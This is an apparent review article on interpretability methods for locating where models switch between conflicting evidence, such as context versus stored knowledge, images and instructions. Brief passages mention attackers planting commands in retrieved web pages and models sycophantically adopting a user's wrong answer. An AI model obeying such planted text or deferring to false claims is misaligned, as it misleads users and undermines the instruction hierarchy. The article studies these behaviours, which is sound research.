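# Where in the forward pass models switch between conflicting sources of evidence

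## How a model builds an answer and what a switch between sources could mean

A language model often has to produce a single answer from conflicting evidence. A retrieved document may contradict a fact the model learned in training, a photograph may show a blue banana, a user may insist on a wrong answer, or two instructions in one conversation may be incompatible. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, try to find where in the network one source comes to determine the answer. They usually report a layer, for example that the output "switches" at layer 16 or two thirds of the way up the network. Two such numbers may describe quite different events, even in the same model.

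*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" as its standard example. The text supports London, the *context answer*. The knowledge that the model learned in training and holds in its weights supports Paris, the *stored answer*. Papers in the field call this second source parametric knowledge, which means the same thing as "stored knowledge".

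### From prompt to prediction

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are mostly short words and pieces of longer ones. "France" and "London" are typically one token each, while a rarer word such as "photoperiodism" may split into several (an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,000 numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. One run from the input tokens to the prediction of the next token is a *forward pass*. GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, has 12 layers, and the largest open models in these experiments have 80. To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers use *relative depth*, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 16 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.5.

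Each layer contains an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (also called an MLP). Neither block replaces the vector at a token position. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ for the stream between the two blocks of that layer,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

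After the last layer, the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added. Nearly all the work in this field that measures what each layer contributes relies on this sum.

An attention block consists of many *attention heads* working in parallel. At each token position, a head computes a set of weights, which sum to one, over that position and the ones before it. It then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. If a head working at the end of the prompt puts most of its weight on "London", it brings information about London to the end of the prompt. A feed-forward block cannot do this because it processes each position separately. It usually transforms the information already at a position and supplies facts stored in the model's weights. Roughly, then, feed-forward blocks supply Paris and attention heads copy London. This is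 a simplification, partly because attention heads also help recall facts.

Each position in the prompt can attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position therefore has access to the entire prompt. The network also predicts the first token of the answer from there, so it is the *answer position*. It rarely holds the question mark, because chat software appends a marker that opens the model's turn, and some experimenters add the beginning of a reply, such as "I believe the answer is (", so that the next token gives the answer.

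At the top of the stack the network multiplies the stream at the answer position by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one number per token, its *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Logits matter here mainly through their differences. If London's logit exceeds Paris's by 1, London is about 2.7 times as probable; if by 3, about 20 times. The difference between two candidate answers is the *margin*, and for this prompt it is the context answer minus the stored answer:

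$$m = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Paris}})\cdot h_L,$$

where $u$ denotes a token's row in $W_U$ and $h_L$ the stream after the last layer. A positive margin favours London.

Since $h_L$ is a sum, $m$ is also a sum, and each layer contributes to it. Projecting what one layer added onto the output vocabulary shows which tokens' logits it raised or lowered. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this technique direct logit attribution. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block and before the unembedding. According to Barez and colleagues, for any fixed input, most of that step folds into the neighbouring weights, leaving a single scaling factor. That factor changes the size of a margin but not its sign.

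### The conflicts

The conflict between London and Paris is one between context and stored knowledge. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls this a context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from an intra-memory conflict, in which contradictory training data made the model uncertain before it received any prompt. The practical concern is retrieval, where a search step adds documents to the prompt. Augenstein's group found that context-memory conflicts are rare in text that a search actually retrieved, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their effect. Almost all experiments that trace layers use artificial conflicts.

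A false sentence in the prompt creates a conflict only if the model has also stored the true answer, which has to be checked. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated an influential experiment built on prompts like "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". With the false sentence removed, GPT-2 small ranked the true completion first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, though the original experimenters had described the set as filtered to include only prompts where it did so. On the rest, the model had no clear stored answer for the context to override.

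Vision-language models can also draw on images. An encoder turns the image into vectors, which in most designs enter the residual stream as extra token positions, often hundreds of them. The *image answer*, the one the image supports, may conflict with a piece of text or with an association the model learned in training. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) show models a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. They count an item as a conflict only if the model favors the expected answer when it gets no image. *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* (2026) extends the problem to video with sound.

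Instructions can conflict as well. An AI agent may find instructions in the operator's system prompt, the user's message, a configuration file, notes from an earlier session and the output of a tool (*Position, Role or Label?*, 2026). Developers usually want an *instruction hierarchy*, in which the system prompt takes precedence over the user, and the user over anything a tool returns. A command in a retrieved web page therefore ranks lowest, and an attacker who plants one hopes that the model will obey it anyway. These conflicts are about what the model should do rather than which fact is true. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) pair a system prompt that demands output in JSON, a data format, with a user who wants plain prose. One token cannot show which instruction the model followed, so they run an automatic checker over the whole reply, and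 the margin used for London and Paris has no obvious counterpart.

A model's stored knowledge can also conflict with a user's wrong claim. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, use multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly (helium, in their example), add a line in which the user names a wrong option (hydrogen), and keep the cases where the model agrees with the user. An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), uses much the same contrast. Because a user's claim is text in the prompt, this is a special case of conflict between context and stored knowledge. It deserves separate treatment because the claim may be nothing more than an option letter, and models change their answers even without being given a rival answer, as when the user only asks "Are you sure?"

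The conflicts also differ in where the evidence is located, which affects every measurement. "London" occupies one known token position, while an image is spread over many. A style instruction applies to the whole reply. Stored knowledge isn't in the prompt, so it has no token position until a block writes it into the residual stream.

### Five methods

The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state:

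$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

At the last layer, this returns the model's own output. At layer 10, it shows which answer would lead if the remaining layers added nothing. The method is popular because it needs no training and takes one matrix product per reading. It can only show information that already lies along the directions the output layer uses, so it can miss information in middle layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$.

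A *probe* avoids this problem by learning its own direction. The experimenter records activations at one layer for many prompts, labels each prompt by which answer won (London or Paris), and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to predict the label from the activations. High accuracy on new prompts shows that a classifier can extract this information from the layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses it.

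*Activation patching* tests use directly. It takes two prompts that differ in one respect. The experimenter runs the source prompt and saves its activations, runs the target prompt as a baseline, then runs the target prompt again with one saved activation swapped in:

$$h_\ell^{\text{target}} \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{source}}.$$

If the output moves towards that of the source run, the swapped activation carried something that matters. Chen and colleagues express the result as a share,

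$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{target}}}{m_{\text{source}} - m_{\text{target}}},$$

which is 0 if the swap changed nothing and 1 if it reproduced the source run's margin in full. The swap may cover every token position, one position, one attention head or a single direction within the stream, and the choice of site affects the answer a good deal.

The choice of prompts also affects which layers activation patching picks out. Minder and colleagues add an instruction to the France prompt, either "Ignore the context" or "Only listen to the context". Patching activations between two prompts that differ only in that instruction shows where the choice of source takes effect. If both prompts say to ignore the context but one asks about France and the other about Italy, patching picks out the layers that bring in the stored answer. If both say to listen to the context but give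 different false capitals, London and Rome, it picks out the layers that bring in the context answer. Even with the same method and model, there is no reason to expect these comparisons to yield a single layer.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts, and measures what the model loses. Using the average disrupts the stream less, since later layers still receive a typical contribution from that component. A related method multiplies a head's attention to one token by a constant. Dotsinski and colleagues use 0 to switch a head off and 5 or 50 to amplify it.

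*Steering* changes behaviour by writing to the stream. The additive form replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ a strength. The other form replaces $h$ with $h + (T - v\cdot h)\,v$, where $v$ has length one, which sets the stream's component along $v$ to a fixed value $T$. Steering can push the stream into states no prompt would produce, whereas patching can only insert what some other prompt produced. In one of the settings that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tried, 98.3% of the output consisted of repetition loops, even though the setting had seemed to raise compliance with the system prompt.

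### An eight-layer example

In this example, an eight-layer network receives the France prompt. The example leaves out normalisation, and the original token vector at the answer position favours neither city. The first four layers add nothing to the margin between London and Paris. Layers 5 and 6 recall the fact about France and shift the margin towards Paris, then layers 7 and 8 copy London from the context. The last two columns show the run repeated with one change, stronger recall at layer 5.

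| Layer | Adds to margin | Running margin | Adds, with stronger recall | Running margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 each | 0 | 0 each | 0 |
| 5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 |
| 7 | +2.0 | −0.5 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 8 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

In the original run, London wins by 1.0, and the logit lens, which reads the running margin, shows Paris ahead until layer 8. Layer 8 is the smaller of the two copying steps, and it looks like the point where the model switches to the context only because the margin crosses zero there.

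With the stronger recall, Paris wins by 0.5 and London never takes the lead, so there is no crossover. The whole difference between the two runs arises at layer 5, and layers 7 and 8 do exactly what they did before. Someone who compared the runs using only the lens might wrongly conclude that the copying failed in the second.

### What "switch" can mean

The **readout crossover** is the first layer at which the logit lens stably ranks the eventual winner above its rival, layer 8 in the original run. The ranking has to be stable because running margins fluctuate from layer to layer. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, track images such as the blue banana and look for the first layer at which the logit for the image answer exceeds the logit for the expected one and still does so a layer later. For each answer they take the best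 of six spellings ("blue", "Blue", "BLUE" and so on), since tracking only one can miss the answer altogether. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) reports an "onset layer", where a gap in the lens reading passes 0.03 and persists for at least three layers, and *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs* reports a "snap layer", where the top prediction stops changing. These rules can disagree about the same run. With the stronger recall in the example, a rule that requires the context answer to overtake returns no layer, while a rule based on the eventual winner returns layer 5, because Paris leads from there to the end.

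The **earliest predictive layer**, the first layer at which the margin predicts which answer will win, may come well before the lead changes. After layer 5, the running margin is −1.0 in the run that London wins and −2.5 in the run that Paris wins. Paris leads in both, but a threshold at −2 already separates them, three layers before the crossover. Vankadaru and DuTell use a similar method on real models, projecting a middle layer onto the two candidate answers and using the difference as a score, with no training. On three 32-layer models of the LLaVA family, the score at layer 20 ranks a random case that the image wins above a random case that it loses 80 to 83% of the time.

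This layer is harder to pin down with trained probes, because it depends on the probe and on how much accuracy counts as prediction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained three standard kinds of linear probe on the same conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B, a 32-layer model, and the probes' accuracy peaked at layers 14, 20 and 26. A classifier that saw no activations, only a description of the prompt (which two instructions clashed, in what style, and which one was in the system slot), reached 80% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The best probe reached 97%. So a good part of the outcome was predictable before the first layer ran, and an early layer that predicts it may encode little more than the type of prompt.

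**Transfer depth** is the first layer after which more of the decisive evidence sits at the answer position than at its source. Evidence has to move from its own token positions to the answer position before it can affect the answer, and patching can track this move. Suppose the source run uses a prompt whose first sentence is "The capital of France is beautiful", and that layers 7 and 8 then have nothing to copy and add 0, with everything else unchanged. That run ends at −2.5 and the original ends at +1.0, a gap of 3.5. Patching the source run's state into the original at the position of "London" has an effect of 1 after layer 6, because neither layer has copied the evidence yet. After layer 7 the effect drops to 1.5/3.5, or 0.43, because layer 7 has already made its copy. At the answer position, the effect rises from 0 after layer 6 to 0.57 after layer 7 and 1 after layer 8. The transfer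 depth is therefore layer 7, a relative depth of 0.875.

Vankadaru and DuTell run this procedure on images, using a grayscale copy of the picture for the source run. They swap states in one of eight bands of layers and look for the depth at which the curve for the image positions crosses the curve for the answer position. In eleven models, this depth falls between 0.53 and 0.74. As they acknowledge, the curves had to cross somewhere, because patching the image in the first band changes everything downstream, and patching the answer position in the last band replaces the state that the output layer reads. Only the location of the crossing is therefore informative. It indicates where evidence arrives, but not whether that evidence determines the answer. In the eight-layer network, the transfer depth is 7 with or without the stronger recall, even though the source that determines the answer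 changes.

**Choice layer.** Finally, the network may represent which source to use separately from either answer. Suppose layer 4 writes a vector at the answer position that means "use the context", and layer 7 copies London only if it finds that vector there. Suppose also that the vector is perpendicular to $u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Paris}}$, so it contributes exactly zero to the margin and the lens at layer 4 shows a tie whether or not the vector is present. Deleting the vector makes layer 7 add 0 instead of +2.0, so the margin ends at −1.0 and Paris wins. The lens cannot detect this choice at layer 4, but patching, steering, or a probe trained on enough prompts of both kinds could.

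Deleting the vector after layer 5 or layer 6 works just as well, but deleting it after layer 7 does nothing, because layer 7 has already used it. A choice layer is therefore a range of layers, from the one that writes the choice to the last one that reads it. The choice also doesn't guarantee the result. With the stronger recall, the model answers "Paris" even though the vector encodes "use the context".

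Something like this hidden step occurs in real models. Minder and colleagues studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to obey instructions about which source to use, and could reverse the preferred source by patching attention outputs in layers 12 to 16. In one direction of the swap, however, the context answer stayed improbable in the intermediate states until after layer 24. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap for user claims in the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the state at the answer position began to undo the effect of the user's opinion from around layer 12, but the logit lens showed all four options near chance until after layer 16.

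## Behavioural experiments on which source wins

Researchers can also study how a model chooses between sources by changing the prompt and counting how often it gives each answer. These counts show how much variation an explanation of the model's internals has to account for. The same model may answer "Paris" or "London" depending on how well it knows the fact, how the false claim is phrased, what the instructions ask for and even how the question begins. With images, the answer also depends on how clear the picture is and how strongly the model expects a particular answer.

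### Stubborn models and gullible ones

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, created conflicts by swapping one name for another in a passage. In one example, the passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the question asks whom the US fought in the First World War. They measured how often a model gave the original answer (Germany), counting only cases where it gave either that answer or the substitute (Taiwan). In the T5 family, on questions whose answers had appeared in training, this share rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

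Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models had kept their stored answers in earlier experiments because swapping a false answer into a passage left it incoherent. For example, a passage edited to call London the capital of the USA may still mention the Washington Monument. They repeated the swaps, and the models again tended to keep their stored answers. They then had ChatGPT write new passages that supported the false answer throughout. Given only two such passages, GPT-4 kept its stored answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 65.4% when one passage supported the stored answer and one opposed it. The order of the passages also mattered, though less for GPT-4 than for some other models. Llama2-7B kept its stored answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last.

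### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such results seem contradictory because they come from different situations, and predicts what should matter most in each:

- **Single-source updating:** the model sees one document, and nothing in the prompt brings up its own answer. The coherence of the document should matter most.
- **Competitive integration:** the stored answer is also in play, because the model has already given it or another passage supports it. The outcome should depend on how well the model knows the fact.
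- **Task-appropriate selection:** the instructions name the source to use, which can override both coherence and knowledge.

Jeripity Venkata put 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, to five models. With one false sentence in front of the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When they had already answered the question in an earlier turn, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. When GPT-5.5 was only told its earlier answer within a single message, it still gave the false answer 98.2% of the time. The false sentence had less effect on well-known facts. GPT-5.5 switched on 94.6% of the questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of those about famous ones, and Llama 4 Maverick on 84.6% and 53.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate hardly differed between the two.

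Support for the framework is uneven. The message after the model's own answer began "New source disagrees". The single-source prompt had no such warning, so the warning may account for part of the drop. Llama also resisted false claims about famous subjects when it had not answered beforehand, which the framework doesn't predict. The coherence prediction went untested because every document was one plain sentence. The best evidence for it is still Xie and colleagues' comparison of swapped and freshly written passages.

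Popularity may also be an incomplete measure of how firmly a model holds a fact. Augenstein reports that documents more easily override facts that never change than facts that change often, and that how often a fact changes predicted the outcome better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata used the number of Wikidata edits as a proxy for how often a fact changes and found that it didn't improve on predictions from popularity alone. But who directed a film doesn't change, so those edits probably reflect little more than editorial activity.

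### Instructions about which source to use

The third regime comes from *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which kept the conflicting facts the same and changed the task. When the task called for the model's own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with that knowledge, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. Telling the model to ignore the passage was therefore not enough when the passage was plausible.

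Jeripity Venkata found much better compliance in some models. On 100 questions, all five models gave the document's false answer every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave it 6% of the time, Claude 8%, Llama 51% and DeepSeek V3 71%. That prompt also warned that the document might contain errors. The document was a single sentence, whereas Sun and colleagues used a full passage. Either difference could explain why GPT-5.5 did much better than GPT-5.2.

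An instruction can also change which source a model follows without appearing to do so. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models false news passages about events that took place before their training data ended. One prompt asked for the answer the model believed correct, and the other asked it to verify that the passage was trustworthy and then answer from it. The second prompt raised o4-mini's rate of false answers from 33.9% to 87.0%, and GPT-5.1's from 42.7% to 74.8%. On a set of later events, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for any check raised the rate in all five models tested. The priority given to the passage is therefore a more likely cause than the request to verify it, although the prompts also differed in other wording. These results count only final answers, so they don't show which layers the instruction affects.

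### The phrasing of the false claim

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways each and tested them on 18 Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, dropping two that knew too few of the facts. After the claim that London is the capital of France, for example, they asked separately whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. They counted a model as following the claim only if it rejected Paris and accepted London.

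Averaged over the models, talking as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") worked unusually well, as did commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", a formal tone and appeals to authority. Hedged claims, reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes ...") and counterfactuals did badly.

Gullibility doesn't explain all of these results. "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" doesn't assert that London is the capital, so a model that answers "Paris" has read the sentence correctly. "Suppose London is the capital of France" was one of the persuasive phrasings, but a model that then accepts London may just be going along with the supposition. All of these prompts contain the word "London", so an explanation of the model's internals that only tracks how "London" is copied would leave out whatever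 distinguishes the prompts. Many of them are also things a user might say, which makes them relevant to the experiments on agreement with users.

Larger Llama and Gemma models tended to follow the claims less often. This isn't simply because larger models know more, since Du and colleagues tested each model only on facts it could answer unaided. Instruction tuning also usually made models follow the claims less often, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed them about 18 percentage points more often than its base model.

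### A reproduction on 31 models

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested Pythia and GPT-2, two older families of open models, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The 62,992 prompts all used this template and paired every country with every other country's capital. The models gave the answer they had learned in training (here, Warsaw) more often if they were larger (the largest had 2.8 billion parameters) and if the country appeared often in training text.

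Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2, eleven from Qwen3 and nine from Ministral-3. The Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models include base versions, trained only to continue text, and versions with further training (post-training) as assistants or reasoners. The prompts covered capitals and five other relations. The table shows how often the stored answer won on average, how that share correlates with model size across all 31 models, and how many percentage points post-training added to it.

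| Relation | Prompts | Stored answer wins | Rank correlation with size | Qwen3 post-training | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | +0.48 | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | +0.80 | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | +0.81 | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | +0.77 | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
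| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | +0.81 | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | +0.43 | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |

The correlation with size is positive throughout, but part of it reflects facts that small models never learned. Even with no false claim in the prompt, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of a single book, so they had no stored answer. Capitals are a fairer test, since models from 1.4 billion parameters up recall at least 85% of them. The trend is less regular for capitals. Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital on 29% of prompts, and the larger Pythia-12B preferred it on 51%.

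The effect of a country's frequency held in 17 of the 31 models and disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may store even rare capitals firmly. The result for Qwen3-14B may have a simpler explanation, because with this template the model almost never gave the stored capital for either common or rare countries, so there was little variation for frequency to explain.

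Post-training generally made Qwen3 more likely to follow the context and the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 less likely to. Some of the changes were very large. On book authors, the share of stored answers fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct. However, all the models received plain text without chat formatting and had only ten tokens to answer. This keeps the comparison equal but puts chat and reasoning models in conditions they weren't trained for.

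### Small changes to the prompt

The question's wording had the largest effect. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false statement fixed and asked for the capital in five ways. Qwen3-14B gave the stored capital 0% of the time with the original question-and-answer format, 95% when the prompt ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is", and 71% without "Of course". Testing only the original format would have suggested that the model always follows its context. Swings of more than 80 points occurred in every model family except GPT-2, where the largest was 16.

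Unrelated text between the false statement and the question also had a strong effect in at least one model family. Inserting 128 tokens about plant-cell biology there raised the share of context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. The share was only 41% when the biology text came before the false statement and the statement came right before the question, so recency doesn't explain the effect. The same insertion between statement and question lowered the share by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model, but raised it in a few other models. By contrast, a coherent passage elaborating the false claim raised the share in all 31 models.

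Two further changes, tested on Pythia, suggest that much of "following the context" in small models is copying. Stating the false claim twice raised the share of context answers to between 85% and 97% at every size. When the claim was changed to "The capital of Poland is not London", which gives no reason to answer "London", the share fell from 51% to 9% in Pythia-12B but went from 96% to 97% in the 160-million-parameter model.

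### What an average switch layer leaves out

Fouilhé and colleagues also applied the logit lens to all 31 models. They computed the margin (context answer minus stored answer) at the answer position after every layer, and averaged it over 500 capital prompts in each of four conditions (with and without the biology text, with and without "not"). In every family, the two capitals separated decisively only in the second half of the network.

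This result is broad, but it shows when the choice becomes readable through the lens, which may be later than when the model makes it. In the Llama model that Minder and colleagues studied, the choice could take effect well before the lens showed it. Averaging can also obscure the timing. If the model follows the context on some prompts and stored knowledge on others, positive and negative margins partly cancel, so the mean can stay near zero in layers where the margins on individual prompts are already clearly positive or negative.

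An average of switch layers has a similar problem, because it depends on how often each source wins. Suppose that in a 32-layer model the readout crossover comes at layer 18 when the context answer wins and at layer 26 when the stored answer wins. If the context wins on 29% of the prompts, as in Pythia-2.8B, the average is 23.7, although no run crosses over at that depth. If the biology text raises the context's share to 93%, the average falls by about five layers to 18.6, even though both crossover layers stay the same.

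The crossover may also move with the wording, even among runs of the same kind. The lens conditions varied the filler and the negation but not the question, so it is unknown whether Qwen3-14B separates the capitals at the same depth when "Of course" reverses its answers. A switch layer measured with the original template would describe only runs in which the model answers from the context, because Qwen3-14B almost always does so with that template.

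## Reading the leading answer and the conflict from each layer

Researchers can look for a switch without altering the run by saving every layer's activations and reading them afterwards. The logit lens shows which answer leads at each layer. Researchers can also train probes to predict other things, such as whether the prompt contains a conflict or which source the model will follow. Both methods show only what information a layer holds. Some groups also used patching or ablation to check whether the model uses that information, and the results don't always agree.

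### The blue banana in ten models

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied the lens to ten vision-language models. Their pictures show 493 objects in the wrong colour and 727 pairs of objects whose usual size relation is reversed. A picture's crossover is the first layer at which the image answer ("blue") leads the stored answer ("yellow") and still leads at the next layer. The table gives the mean crossover and the share of pictures on which the image answer leads after the last layer.

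| Model | Layers | Mean crossover layer, colour | Relative depth, colour | Image wins, colour | Relative depth, size | Image wins, size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 30 | 10.8 | 0.36 | 91% | 0.49 | 70% |
| LLaVA-Next | 32 | 12.7 | 0.40 | 82% | 0.47 | 64% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 32 | 13.5 | 0.42 | 91% | 0.53 | 75% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 28 | 16.8 | 0.60 | 96% | 0.61 | 92% |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 19.9 | 0.62 | 92% | 0.70 | 58% |
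| InternVL2-8B | 32 | 21.2 | 0.66 | 58% | 0.55 | 76% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 19.8 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.64 | 85% |
| InternVL2-26B | 48 | 17.7 | 0.37 | 87% | 0.54 | 74% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 40 | 20.6 | 0.52 | 91% | 0.45 | 81% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 80 | 45.6 | 0.57 | 96% | – | – |

On colour questions, the crossover comes anywhere from 36% to 71% of the way up the network. InternVL2-8B crosses later than BLIP-2 on colour but much earlier on size, so the crossover depth isn't a fixed property of a model. The size results are less trustworthy, though. When the question changed from "Which is bigger?" to "Which is smaller?", agreement fell to 48–54%, so the models may be reacting to keywords instead of comparing the objects.

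Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that larger models cross over earlier. On colour, this is true of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, but the larger LLaVA-v1.5 model crosses over later than the smaller one, at 0.52 compared with 0.42.

They also tried eight wordings of the colour question on three of the smaller models. The same answer won in 94% of comparisons with the original wording, and all eight wordings agreed on 82% of the pictures. These models were much steadier than the text models that changed their answer at "Of course". InternVL2-26B was less stable. Its image wins fell to 55–57% with "Can you tell me the color of …" and "Describe the color of …", but stayed above 76% with every other wording.

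### Which measurements predict success

The image answer can win even when the crossover comes late. LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2-8B cross at similar depths, but the image answer wins on 96% of pictures in LLaVA-OneVision and 58% in InternVL2-8B. The final margin (image answer minus stored answer) is 3.2 to 5.7 in LLaVA-OneVision and BLIP-2, but only 0.6 to 1.0 in InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-Next. Across the seven smaller models, the final margin has a rank correlation of 0.85 with the share of image wins.

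Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compare crossover depth with success only through examples like this one. The figures in the table give a rank correlation of about −0.36 between the two across the same seven models, so later crossovers go with slightly fewer wins. The final margin predicts success better, but this is almost guaranteed because an image win is a positive final margin. That second correlation compares the average size of a quantity with how often that quantity exceeds zero.

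Their third candidate, encoding strength, is more interesting because it is measured in earlier layers. They ran each model on the blue banana and on an ordinary yellow one, and measured the distance between the two sets of activations three quarters of the way to the crossover. This distance has a correlation of only 0.20 with success. Comparing it across models means little, since it ranges from 3.8 in LLaVA-Next to 178.6 in DeepSeek-Janus-Pro, and much of that range may reflect how large each model's activations are. Within a model, where this problem doesn't arise, the average distance on pictures that the image answer won was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance on pictures that it lost, so the models encoded the odd colour about as strongly when they failed as when they succeeded.

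Linear probes gave a similar result. In the seven smaller models, their AUC was at least 0.86 a tenth of the way through the layers and at least 0.987 by halfway. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes were about as confident on pictures the model got wrong as on those it got right. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues infer that the models encode the colour but then fail to use it.

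That is plausible, but the probes support a slightly weaker claim. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues say in their limitations section that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. Their probes may therefore have learned to tell recoloured pictures from normal ones, which a classifier could do without identifying the colour as blue.

### The patching and steering checks

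To test whether these layers affect the answer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched activations from the yellow-banana run into the blue-banana run, on 100 colour items in each of nine models. They patched near the crossover, at about two layers below the mean crossover layer in the three models for which they show examples. Replacing the activations at every token position changed the answer from the image answer to the stored one in 60 to 84% of cases, while replacing them only at the last position did so in 0 to 1%.

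The first figure, though high, doesn't show where the crossover happens. Once the experimenter replaces the state at every position, nothing of the blue banana remains in the stream, and the upper layers repeat what they computed for the yellow one. The answer should therefore change whichever layer the experimenter swaps. For the same reason, it is unsurprising that no answer moved from the stored colour to the image colour.

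In partial swaps, replacing only the image positions changed 51 to 84% of answers, while replacing only the text positions changed at most 2%. So near the crossover, most of the evidence about colour is still at the image positions, and later layers can retrieve it again even if someone overwrites the answer position. This fits the transfer depths of 0.53 to 0.74 that Vankadaru and DuTell found.

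In seven of the nine models, replacing the image positions had nearly the same effect as a full swap. The exceptions were InternVL2-8B, with 81% of the full effect, and Qwen2-VL-7B, with 70%. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the gap to architecture and note that it disappears in the larger versions. The depth of the swap may also explain it. These two models have the latest crossovers, so more of the evidence had already moved to text positions when the swap was made, and their larger versions cross earlier.

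Finally, they tried steering three of the models. The first method took the average difference in activations between recoloured and normal pictures over 200 training items and added it at every token position. The second used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, to strengthen 50 features linked to the recoloured pictures and weaken 50 linked to the normal ones. The largest gain was 3.8 percentage points, in InternVL2-8B, where the second method corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. This was the best of five layers, apparently chosen on the same 293 pictures, so the true gain is probably smaller.

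Steering worked best well before the crossover. In InternVL2-8B, adding the average difference gained 3.4 points at layer 3, 2.4 at layers 6 and 13, nothing at layer 19 and 0.3 at layer 26. The paper gives this model's crossover as layer 21 in one place and layer 26 in another, but steering did little near either layer.

### Misleading labels

A lens can also show an answer that leads for several layers and then loses. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, produced this pattern by asking models to label short animal descriptions "dog" or "cat" after eight labelled examples. In the misleading version, all eight examples are labelled "cat" and the description that follows fits a dog. Six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters got 0 to 12% of these items right, compared with 51 to 86% when the example labels were balanced.

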